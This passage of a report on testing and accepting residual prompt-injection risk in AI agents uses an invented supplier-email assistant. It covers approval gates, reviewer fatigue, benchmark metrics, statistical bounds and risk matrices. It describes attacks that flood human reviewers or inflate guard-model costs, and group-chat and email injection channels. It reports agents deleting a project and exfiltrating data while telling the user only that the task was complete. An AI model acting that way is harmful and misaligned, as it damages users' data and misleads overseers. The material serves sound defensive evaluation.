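The rules themselves let through few of the unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. For private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked all the unwanted private-data actions without blocking any wanted ones, but participants could not have known when they wrote the rules that every private-data action in the simulation would be unwanted.

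It is unclear why this group approved more. Its prompts covered only the actions for which someone had chosen "ask", so its approval rate isn't directly comparable with those of the other groups. The simulation also involved no real money or data. Still, the result shows that the protection an "ask" rule provides depends on the decision the person then makes. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a permission system protects anyone.

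### When people switch a control off

A control that interrupts people too often may lose its effect altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or had weaknesses that would let this happen. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approving each action, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, for instance by showing a routine command that ran a harmful script. Some reports fall into both groups.

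False blocks also led users to turn off protections. Sandboxes, which restrict the files a command can reach, blocked legitimate work such as building or testing a program. The software then offered to run the command again without the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off entirely. One user disabled a protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

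These reports show that the harm from false blocks includes the attacks and accidents that follow when someone removes the control. They can't show how often such damage happens or how many users keep their controls on, because people mostly post about an agent when something has gone wrong. Many users also grant standing permissions that skip future prompts.

Zhong and colleagues suggest moving the review to the end. Their file system, YoloFS, stores an agent's changes separately until the user accepts or rejects them together. During the work, it prompts the user only about sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. For the supplier-email assistant, a buyer could check a batch of draft payments before any money moves, though this would cause some delay.

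### The time cost in the supplier-email example

The daily time a company spends on approvals is

tool calls × review rate × time per review

The supplier-email assistant makes 4,000 tool calls a day. A gate tested with *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, sent 0.89 per cent of calls in ordinary tasks to a person for review. At that rate, the assistant would generate about 36 reviews a day. The median review time with the consequence screen was 33.2 seconds, so these reviews would take about 20 minutes a day, or 83 hours over 250 working days. The table compares these times with those for a 5 per cent review rate and for the short description.

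| Review rate | Reviews a day | Short description, 16.3 seconds each | Statement of the consequence, 33.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89% | 36 | 10 minutes a day, 41 hours a year | 20 minutes a day, 83 hours a year |
| 5% | 200 | 54 minutes a day, 226 hours a year | 111 minutes a day, 461 hours a year |

The review rate and the times come from different studies, with different tasks and people, so the results are rough guides. A gate that guards payments and contracts may well need stricter rules and send more calls to review. The times are also medians, and a few long investigations would raise the average and the total without changing the median. A company should replace both numbers with its own as soon as it has them.

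At the lower rate, the consequence screen adds about 42 hours of staff time a year. Suppose 12 unsafe requests reach the reviewers in a year. If the approval rates from Hossain and colleagues' study held, the reviewers would approve about 6.6 of them with the short description and 2.9 with the consequence screen. The company would therefore spend about 11 hours of staff time for each unsafe approval it avoided. That is little time to spend preventing a payment to a fraudster, but a lot to spend preventing a misleading reminder to a colleague.

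Wrong refusals by reviewers could take more staff time than the reviews. Volunteers using the consequence screen refused 14.2 per cent of legitimate requests. If nearly all of the 36 daily requests are legitimate, that means about five false blocks a day. At an assumed ten minutes each to contact someone and repeat the task, they would take 51 minutes, compared with 20 for the reviews. The volunteers expected many unsafe requests and may have been more suspicious than purchasing staff would be, so the real number of false blocks could be lower. Even so, a budget that counts only review time would leave out a large part of the total.

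The review rate may also affect how well people review. When several people share 36 requests over a day, they have time to read each one. A single reviewer with 200 requests a day would pass 50 well before midday, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 per cent after 50 prompts.

### Attacks on the reviewers' time

An outsider can add to the reviewers' work without getting any harmful action approved, and loses nothing when the reviewers refuse. Each email that leads to a doubtful tool call takes a reviewer about half a minute. A hundred extra reviews would add 55 minutes.

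The greater danger is that the extra requests weaken the control. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. The simulation used 125 agent actions that Turan had chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57 per cent of the dangerous ones, while sending 64 per cent of the actions let through 42 per cent. Reviewing less was safer because the reviewer had more attention left for the actions that needed it.

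This result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way, and Turan did not test it on human reviewers. The percentages are also high because the automated part of the system was weak on such difficult cases. But the model explains why a flood of harmless requests can help a harmful one get approved, and why sending fewer routine actions to a person gives some protection, though a large enough flood still overwhelmed the simulated reviewer.

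Replacing human reviewers with an automated one does not remove the problem. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that hostile text could make a guard model use 13 to 63 times more tokens, which makes it more expensive to run.

A company can limit how much of the review queue any one outsider can fill. It could group similar requests from the same sender into one decision, or use a fixed rule to refuse clear violations without human review, as the supplier-email gate already does with payments to unregistered accounts. It also has to decide what happens to requests that nobody reviews in time. If they are approved automatically, an attacker can get requests past the gate by filling the queue. If they expire, the attacker can only cause delays, but some of the delayed payments will be owed to innocent suppliers.

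## Testing for effects that fall short of the blocked outcome

Most published tests of prompt injection count how often an attack reaches a stated goal, such as sending out a file, and treat all other runs alike. They would not detect an attack that only delayed a payment or skewed a summary. Attacks with a success rate of 0 per cent may therefore still have had effects.

### What a success rate leaves out

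*LivePI* ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with working email, chat and web access and a small cryptocurrency wallet, all controlled by the researchers. Its 169 attacks arrived through seven channels, including email, group chat and shared documents. The attacks had five goals, such as forwarding a summary of the user's inbox, turning off the firewall or transferring cryptocurrency.

Each run gets two marks. A is 1 if the hostile text affected the run, for example by changing the agent's plan, its tool calls or its final answer. M is 1 if the run achieved the attacker's goal. An attack succeeds only if both are 1:

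success = A × M

The first condition keeps unrelated mistakes from counting as attacks. But the product is also 0 when A is 1 and M is 0. Suppose a hostile email tells the supplier-email assistant to forward a contract. The assistant tries, the gate blocks the attempt, and the assistant then marks the email as urgent. This run scores the same as one in which the assistant ignored the hostile text.

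Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 10.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate also varied greatly by channel. All 15 group-chat attacks worked on all five models, probably in part because OpenClaw gives group messages the same label as the user's own when it passes them to the model. Email attacks succeeded between 2 and 20 per cent of the time.

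The researchers then added a two-layer defence. The first layer searches incoming text for suspicious patterns, and the second applies fixed rules to each tool call. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested with the defence, the success rate fell from 27.2 per cent to 0. In ordinary tasks, the defence sent 8 of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one.

The researchers caution that they designed the rules for the attacks in the benchmark, and that they did not repeat runs or calculate confidence intervals. They also expect more reviews and blocks in companies that need rules for more tools. For the 0 per cent figure, they counted a call as stopped even if the defence only sent it to a person. A real reviewer might have let some of these calls through, since the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved many unsafe requests.

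Readers can't calculate an influence rate from the published results because the tables include only full successes, although the AI model that graded the runs could also label a run a partial success.

Hossain and colleagues use a similar rule, under which an attacker succeeds only if a forbidden action takes effect. But they also report how often the agents proposed one. In tests with two small models, one agent proposed a forbidden action in 58 of 120 attacked runs and the other in 64. Without a gate, 52 and 58 runs ended in a forbidden action. With the gate, 6 and 7 did. The gate prevented most of the harm, but the agents behind it still tried to do something forbidden about half the time. (The number of proposals is the same with and without the gate by design, because each pair of runs shares its steps up to the gate's first decision.)

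### How much influence a low success rate can hide

Some studies measure effects on text. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, tested an open-source framework for building agents in 14,560 runs. Of their 35 attack goals, 32 required a sensitive action, such as sending an email or transferring money, and three required only that the agent's answer consist of a chosen string of text. According to an AI grader, attacks succeeded 35.7 per cent of the time for the text goals and 2.5 per cent for the action goals, so the combined rate of 5.3 per cent describes neither group well.

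Ying and colleagues also counted partial compliance, such as an agent that started the attacker's action but got the details wrong. A grader with fixed rules found this in 2.0 per cent of runs, and an AI grader found it in 7.3 per cent. They call partial compliance and full success together "broad influence", which occurred in 7.6 per cent of runs according to the fixed rules and 12.6 per cent according to the AI grader. In another 21.6 per cent of runs, the hostile text reached the model but the run met neither of the fixed rules' criteria. Some of those runs may have contained a slightly distorted answer that the rules could not detect.

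*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, found a similar gap in the stronger models. When testers revised their attacks in response to the agent, attacks aimed only at the agent's answer succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 40.6 per cent of cases, and those that required a change in an application succeeded in 7.9 per cent. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4 and 28.5 per cent. The five weaker models were vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

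The choice of goal can therefore decide the result. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write industrial documents, such as inspection reports and customs classifications, and counted altered text alone as a successful attack. Attacks succeeded in 65.1 per cent of 3,000 runs. Attempts to falsify content worked in 74 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the task, and attempts to suppress it worked in 27 to 78 per cent. A test that checked only for forbidden tool calls would have recorded the falsified documents as successful defences.

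### A paired test

Summaries, like rankings, need to be compared with more than one attack-free run, because a language model can give different answers to the same email. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate a computer, applies the same caution to tasks that fail under attack.

A paired test runs each item three times, twice clean and then once with hostile text added. All three runs should use the same model version, settings, tools and gate. They should also start from the same stored memory, since a note saved during one run could affect the next.

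The tester then compares the first clean run with each of the other two. For a supplier email, the comparison covers the key facts (price, quantity, delivery date and bank details), the priority, and any recommendation to staff. An item counts as changed if any of these differs. New wording with the same meaning doesn't count. The tester should settle these rules before looking at any results, because someone who knows an answer came from an attack can easily find a meaningful difference in it.

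The influence rate is

share changed under attack − share changed between clean runs

Any run that reaches the blocked outcome counts toward the attack success rate instead. In the invented results below, which cover 400 supplier emails, no attack got past the gate.

| What changed | Under attack | Between clean runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key facts | 21 | 5 | 4 points |
| Priority | 34 | 10 | 6 points |
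| Recommendation | 12 | 4 | 2 points |
| At least one of these | 56 (14%) | 16 (4%) | 10 points |

(The first three rows add up to more than the last because some emails changed in more than one way.)

The attack success rate is 0 per cent and the influence rate is 10 points. If the two sets of comparisons are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 400 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.020

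and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from roughly 6 to 14 points. The sets are not really independent, because they use the same emails and share a clean run. A paired calculation takes this into account by using the number of emails that changed in both comparisons. If all 16 emails that changed between clean runs also changed under attack, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 13 points. If none did, it would stay at about 6 to 14.

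Subtraction slightly understates the effect, because an email that would have changed anyway can't reveal whether the attack would have changed it. If the attack and normal variation act independently, the attack affects a share *a* of emails, where

0.14 = 0.04 + 0.96*a*

This gives 10.4 per cent, so the correction hardly matters here. It matters much more when the assistant's emails often change between clean runs. If 40 per cent of emails changed between clean runs and 50 per cent changed under attack, the difference would still be 10 points, but *a* would be about 17 per cent.

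The test also can't identify which changes the attack caused. About 40 of the 56 changed emails would have stayed the same without it, but any one of the 56 could be normal variation. For a few important items, such as a notice of new bank details, the tester can run each version many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of how often a prompt leads to a failure settled after about 20 to 50 runs.

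The direction of the changes is also evidence, because normal variation should not favour the attacker. If the attacker wanted a lower priority, the attack is much more likely to be the cause when 28 of the 34 changed priorities went down than when 17 went down and 17 went up. The tester could also add a harmless paragraph of similar length to the second clean run, since any extra text might alter a summary.

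The result depends on which attacks the tester chooses. If every attack were an order to send out contracts, the tester would learn little about the effect of false claims of urgency or requests to leave out a price rise. The list of open routes is a good source of test attacks, and each type of attack needs its own rate. These rates apply only to emails that contain hostile text, so an influence rate of 10 points doesn't mean that a tenth of all supplier email is misleading.

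### What zero failures can show

A few hundred items are enough to detect an influence rate of 10 points, but they reveal much less about rare failures of the gate. If a control fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but also tells reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If researchers studying an AI assistant looked only for stolen data and found none, their result puts no upper bound on the rate of misleading summaries.

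Anthropic hired a company called Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode. Trajectory Labs, which also tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used 72 attack scenarios that it had not shown Anthropic and tried each one ten times.

| Model and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, no permission checks (average) | 0.09% |
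| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

If the 720 attempts on each Claude model were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 720, or 0.42 per cent, for each model. But the ten attempts at each scenario used the same attack on the same model, so they probably tended to end the same way. If the 72 scenarios are the independent units, the bound is about 4 per cent.

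The correct bound probably lies between these figures. A common adjustment divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3 per cent. But nobody can estimate the correlation from a test in which every attempt failed, so it is safer to report both ends of the range.

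Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, where they tested whether software that grades AI-written code would reject good solutions when it had no network access. The software rejected none of the 59 solutions that losing access could have affected, but those solutions came from only 25 tasks. The table compares the bounds from this test with those from the other two.

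| Test with no failures | Every attempt independent | Only groups independent |
|---|---|---|
| *LivePI*, with the defence | 1.8% (169 attacks) | 22% (12 attack techniques) |
| Anthropic's commissioned test, per model | 0.42% (720 attempts) | 4% (72 scenarios) |
| Ding and colleagues | 4.95% (59 solutions) | 11.29% (25 tasks) |

The two columns measure slightly different things, since the last one gives an upper bound on the share of groups in which any failure would occur. Ding and colleagues set out to test for a rejection rate of 3 per cent, and neither of their bounds rules it out. They calculate that ruling it out would have taken 99 independent solutions without a rejection.

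Anthropic's test, which recorded zero successful attacks, counted only those that would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft, fraud or the capture of passwords, so a misleading answer would not have counted. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The result is weak evidence of how much the automated check contributed, because the newer models already resisted nearly every attack without it. Attackers who adapt to a system also do better than fixed test sets suggest. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley cites a later attack from outside the 72 scenarios that succeeded in most of the few runs tried.

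A clean result can still be strong evidence when the harm is fairly common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that finds no harm. If the true rate must be either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, this result reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the true rate must be either 0.1 or 0.05 per cent, the odds of the higher rate fall by less than a quarter, because a clean result was likely either way.

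According to Kaur, 299 independent trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more at the usual 95 per cent confidence. For the supplier-email gate, ruling out a rate of one successful theft per 1,000 hostile emails would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and one per 100,000 would take about 300,000. Few companies could write that many different attacks, and repeating a small set thousands of times would add little evidence.

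### Retesting a control after a change

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test its classifier in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then repeated the test, including a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

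The miss rate across both sets fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. The unseen set provides better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks, because the combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier.

The 2 per cent is why a retest should include the old cases. A company that repeated only its earlier failures would see half of them disappear, but not the new ones that replaced them. As in the paired test, comparing the two versions attack by attack also reveals more than comparing their overall miss rates.

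Anthropic warns that the 7 per cent miss rate comes from attacks Apollo wrote to find weaknesses, and is not the rate on real traffic. The classifier's miss rates were 11 per cent in the 1,053-tester study and 17 per cent on real cases of overreach. These differ from the 7 per cent figure because each test used different cases. A miss rate means little without a description of the attacks used to measure it, and only sampling live traffic can show how often such cases occur.

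Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates, but it raises the question of whether a monitor should step in when an agent makes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. A tester who expects the monitor to step in at the change would record a miss when it correctly waits. The test plan should therefore state the last point at which a block still prevents the harm.

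### Errors by graders and test software

A test can also produce a wrong number without any obvious sign of failure. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) found that 39 of the 43 attack texts in an existing benchmark never reached the agent. The benchmark's software ran these cases anyway and counted them as attacks.

In a paired test, an undelivered attack makes the third run another clean run, which moves the measured influence rate towards zero. If only 4 in 43 attacks arrived, a true influence rate of 10 points would be measured as about 1 point. The tester should confirm from the logs that the hostile text entered the model's input in every attacked run.

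The benchmark also made the opposite error by recording a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent used it correctly for the user's task. On the same recorded runs, this method gave an attack success rate of 21.7 per cent, while checking the values in each tool call gave 1.2 per cent. One small model had a reported attack success rate of 62.8 per cent, but none of the 43 attacks in Shaw's corrected test succeeded against it. Shaw does not call the model safe, partly because the attacks were not adapted to it. The 95 per cent interval for zero successes in 43 attempts also extends to 8.2 per cent.

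The agent's own account is not a reliable substitute for the logs. When an attack did succeed against a stronger model in Shaw's tests, the agent sent out the data and told the user only that the task was complete.

For tool calls, software can check the grader's verdict against what happened. *LivePI* used GPT-5.3 as the grader but also inspected sent emails, transactions and security settings. The paper acknowledges that the grader could be biased, especially since one of the tested models came from the same family. A distorted summary leaves no transaction to inspect, so the grader's judgement matters more.

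Fixed rules and AI graders make different mistakes. In Ying and colleagues' study, the rules counted 13.6 per cent of disguised attacks as successful, while the AI grader counted about 9 per cent. A rule can match a target word or a tool call even if the agent did not carry out the attacker's goal. But the AI grader found more than three times as many cases of partial compliance as the rules did. Ying and colleagues recommend keeping the evidence behind the rules and using the AI grader to choose which runs a person should examine.

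Grading errors change the influence rate in a predictable way if they are equally common with and without hostile text. Suppose a grader recognises 80 per cent of real changes and wrongly reports a change in 5 per cent of unchanged emails. The subtraction then gives

measured difference = true difference × (0.80 − 0.05)

so a measured influence rate of 10 points would mean a true rate of about 13. Hostile text can upset this calculation, because a grader that reads it may follow it too. To reduce the danger, the tester can give the grader only the two outputs, in random order and without saying which came from the attack. The output might still repeat part of the hostile text, however.

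Software can compare priorities, prices and dates without an AI grader. This is most useful for catching omissions, which AI checkers often miss. If each summary has a field for each required detail, software can detect a missing price as an empty field. An AI grader is then needed only for the recommendation and for facts that don't have a field.

People should also grade a random sample of the results without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. The sample needs to include pairs that the grader marked as unchanged, because a reviewer who checks only the reported changes will find the false alarms but none of the missed effects.

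## Rating the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it

Tests measure how often an attack works. To rate the risk, a company also needs to know how many attacks to expect and how much harm each successful one would do. An influence rate of 10 per cent matters far more if thousands of hostile emails arrive each year than if only one does.

### The basic sum

For each effect, the expected loss in a year is

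number of attacks × probability of the effect × cost each time

The losses from all the effects add up to the total.

The figures in the supplier-email example are invented. Of the 250,000 emails a year, 500 are hostile. Without a gate, 2 per cent of the hostile emails, or ten a year, would each lead to a £20,000 payment to a fraudster, so the inherent loss is £200,000 a year.

The gate misses 1 per cent of these payments and has no effect on summaries or priorities. Suppose one hostile email in ten alters a summary, which costs an average of £60 to correct, and one in twenty gets the wrong priority, which costs an average of £200 in late deliveries and extra work. The gate also requires the 83 hours of review a year calculated earlier, at £40 an hour.

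| What remains | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 500 × 2% × 1% × £20,000 | £2,000 |
| Altered summaries | 50 × £60 | £3,000 |
| Wrong priorities | 25 × £200 | £5,000 |
| Review time | 83 hours × £40 | £3,320 |
| Total | | £13,320 |

The gate removes 99 per cent of the payment losses. About 85 per cent of the remaining cost comes from lower-impact effects and review time, so a report that covered only payments would show £2,000 and leave out £11,320. Review time is a cost of the control rather than a risk, but the risk owner has to weigh it because the company pays for it only if it keeps the gate.

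The table leaves out two costs. The first is the time spent sorting out legitimate requests that reviewers refuse, estimated earlier at 51 minutes a day, which would add about £8,500 a year. The second is the theft of contracts, which the gate is also meant to stop. If hostile emails would cause thefts as often as they would cause payments, and the gate missed the same share, one contract would be stolen every ten years. If a theft cost the company £100,000, that would add £10,000 a year to the total.

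Now suppose the company replaces the gate with a person who catches 13.6 per cent of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did. The payment losses become

500 × 2% × 86.4% × £20,000 = £172,800

and make up 96 per cent of the remaining loss, leaving staff time aside. Purchasing staff who look after their own company's money might do better than the testers, but even a person who caught half of the payments would leave a loss of £100,000.

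The control's miss rate therefore determines which effect to address first. Payments cost as much as everything else in the table combined when the gate misses about 5.7 per cent of them. If the gate missed 17 per cent, as Anthropic's classifier did on real cases of overreach, payment losses would be £34,000, and improving the gate would matter more than improving the summaries.

### How far to trust the total

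The £13,320 figure is less precise than it looks. Everything in the table except review time rises with the number of hostile emails, which few companies know because successful attacks can go unnoticed. With 100 hostile emails a year the total would be £5,320, and with 2,500 it would be £53,320.

The rates are uncertain too. If the only evidence for the gate were a test in which it missed none of 72 independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 4 per cent, and payments could cost £8,000 a year. The rates for summaries and priorities are assumed round numbers. The invented paired test in the previous section found differences of 4 percentage points for key facts and 6 for priority. Those differences would mean 20 altered summaries and 30 wrong priorities, which would cost £7,200 in total instead of the £8,000 under the assumed rates.

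*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) recommends handling this uncertainty by giving each input a range. Software picks a value from each range, calculates the loss for one simulated year, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance that a year's loss will exceed a given amount. Management can then compare the curve with the losses it is prepared to bear.

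### Rare, linked and irreversible losses

A curve is also useful because an average doesn't show rare large losses. The company in the example loses an average of £2,000 a year to fraudulent payments, but in most years it will lose nothing, and about once in ten years it will lose £20,000. If the payments occur independently, the chance of a year without one is e^−0.1, or about 90 per cent. The table gives a few points on the curve, for payments alone.

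| Payment loss in one year | With the gate | With a person who catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| At least £20,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| At least £40,000 | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| At least £100,000 | Under 0.001% | 93% |

The amounts can also vary. Suppose one fraudulent payment in 200 were for £2 million. With the gate in place, the expected loss would rise by less than £1,000 a year, to £2,990, but a single payment of that size might bankrupt the company.

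The sum also treats each failure as a separate event, when one cause can produce many. Suppose the gate works perfectly except for a 1 per cent chance each year that a faulty update disables it for the whole year. The expected loss is still £2,000, but the company now has a 1 per cent chance of losing around £200,000, which was almost impossible when the failures were independent. Attackers can also cause linked failures, because someone who gets one payment past a gate is likely to try the method again.

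Lower-impact effects can have a common cause too. Fifty altered summaries about 50 different orders may need 50 small corrections. But if all 50 leave out the same supplier's price rise, the department may sign a year's contract at the wrong price, and an estimated loss of £60 per summary would be far too low.

Money is a poor measure of irreversible harm. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can make a competitor forget a contract it has read. A company can set a separate limit for irreversible effects, such as a maximum probability of one occurring in a given year, and refuse to relax that limit in exchange for savings elsewhere.

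The sum will also be too low if it counts only the company's own losses. The £200 for a wrong priority leaves out the supplier's losses while its complaint waits. An employer's sum would likewise leave out the losses of job candidates displaced by a manipulated résumé. NIST points out that residual risk directly affects end users and other people and communities. Losses to outsiders therefore need their own line, which can give the number of people affected where nobody can sensibly price the harm.

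### The faults of colour-coded matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating a loss. The matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood on one side and categories of severity on the other. An assessor places each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour determines what happens next. Green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow means it should be monitored and reduced if possible, and red means someone has to act.

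The best-known mathematical critique of these grids is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 per cent). It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Krisper repeats an example that uses a matrix from a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The small leak's severity counts as negligible, so its risk is rated medium, while the large leak's risk is rated high. But the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

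Compensating controls create the conditions in which risk matrices perform worst. Cox found that when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse events are rarer, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A gate that blocks serious effects but lets minor ones through produces this correlation.

In the supplier-email example, an assessor using the military matrix might rate a fraudulent payment every ten years as medium risk ("remote" and "critical") and 25 wrong priorities a year as low risk ("probable" and "negligible"). Yet the wrong priorities cost more, at £5,000 a year compared with £2,000 for the payments. A colleague who agreed on the facts but considered 25 a year "frequent" and £20,000 only "marginal" would reverse the two ratings.

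Replacing the words with numbers doesn't help. Some organisations number the categories and multiply them, so a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2 give a score of 6. Krisper objects that the numbers only show rank order, so their product has no meaning. Another common scheme also multiplies by a score for how easily people can detect a fault, which can make an unchanged hazard look much smaller. Detection does reduce the loss if someone can act on it, for instance by stopping a payment the same day, but that reduction belongs in the estimate of the loss.

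The scoring rules can change the ranking. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarizes a review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of 30 oil and gas industry papers. Five of the papers gave the worst risks the lowest numbers, and the others gave them the highest. That choice could affect which risk came first, and so could small changes to the boundaries between categories. A top category of "over $20 million" also puts a loss just above that amount in the same cell as a $50 billion disaster.

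A matrix also cannot add risks together. In the supplier-email example, summaries, priorities and review time could each be rated green, although together they cost more than five times as much as the payments.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants. Matrices, which supporters value because they are simple and seem easy to read, were not always better than a short text. People understood them better when the labels reflected the real steps between categories, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 for likelihoods that increase fivefold. Even with a redesigned matrix, participants answered only 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly, according to *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research centre that ran the study.

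These experiments tested understanding, so they don't show whether managers make better decisions with a matrix. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that they do. Krisper would abandon matrices, while Cox recommends using them cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. When data are scarce, people filling in a matrix have to make the same guesses as they would for the calculation, but the guesses are hidden inside a category. A matrix can still display calculated results if its axes show the actual amounts and frequencies.

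### Accepting, adding controls, narrowing the use or withdrawing

Once a company has estimated the remaining risk, it can accept that risk, add controls, narrow what the system does or withdraw the system. It can also insure against some losses, but a policy that covers fraudulent payments won't help a supplier whose complaint went unread.

The case for accepting the remaining risk depends on what the system is worth. If the supplier-email assistant saves staff one minute per email, it saves about 4,170 hours a year, worth £167,000 at £40 an hour. With the gate, the remaining cost is less than a tenth of this. If the only control is the person who catches 13.6 per cent, the payment losses alone exceed the benefit, and the company would be better off without the assistant. NIST warns that trying to eliminate all negative risk can waste scarce resources, since no organisation can prevent every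 failure.

A favourable total doesn't justify accepting every part of the risk, because a cheap control might still remove some of it. The value of a further control is the loss it prevents minus what it costs to run, including the cost of any new false blocks. On average, halving the gate's miss rate would save £1,000 a year, and halving the number of wrong priorities would save £2,500 a year. The company might halve the wrong priorities with a fixed rule that puts any email about an overdue order near the top of the queue, whatever priority the assistant gives it. A small firm might reasonably pay more than £1,000 a year to improve the gate, since halving the miss rate would cut the yearly chance of losing £20,000 from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent.

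Sometimes nobody knows of an effective control to add. GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, allows a development team to record a risk in the register without a control, but the team must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidance lists several sources of residual risk that are easy to overlook, including interactions between two of an agent's capabilities and hazards specific to a field such as medicine or finance. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, GovTech recommends organisational measures as well as technical ones, such as human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

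Narrowing the system's use works best when one capability carries much of the risk and little of the benefit. David C advises designers to judge the impact of prompt injection by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the system's tools. By that test, the ability to prepare payments is far more dangerous than the ability to look up orders. Removing it would eliminate the £2,000 of expected payment losses, the small chance of a much larger loss, and part of the review time, but staff would have to prepare payments themselves. That may not be worthwhile with the gate in place, but if there were no gate, removing the ability would prevent £200,000 of losses and keep most of the time saved on reading.

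Withdrawing a system is right when no version of it leaves a tolerable risk. David C writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case ...". This applies most clearly where a single failure would be catastrophic or irreversible, because even a very low miss rate leaves some chance of one. NIST goes further and says that when severe harm is happening, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently.

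The main argument against withdrawing the assistant is that the work, and some of the risk, then goes back to people. Clerks also receive false invoices, and they overlook price rises when tired. The fair comparison is between the assistant with its controls and the process that would replace it. NIST notes that human baselines are hard to establish because AI systems do different tasks from people and do the same tasks differently. Even a rough count of past payment errors is still better than assuming the old process had none.

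### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The law will limit this choice for some systems. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, so it likely covers a résumé screener. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that sorts supplier email, unless the assistant also does something on the list.

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, as the text stood on 27 July 2026, requires measures that leave both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk at a level "judged to be acceptable". The provider, the organisation responsible for putting the system on the market or into service, therefore has to rate each risk and also consider the risks together, which a colour-coded matrix can't do.

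The same paragraph sets an order for the measures. First, the provider has to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, it then adds mitigation and control measures for the risks it cannot eliminate. It also has to provide the required information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. A compensating control belongs to the second step, so a provider that relies on one should be able to explain why a safer design would not have removed the risk.

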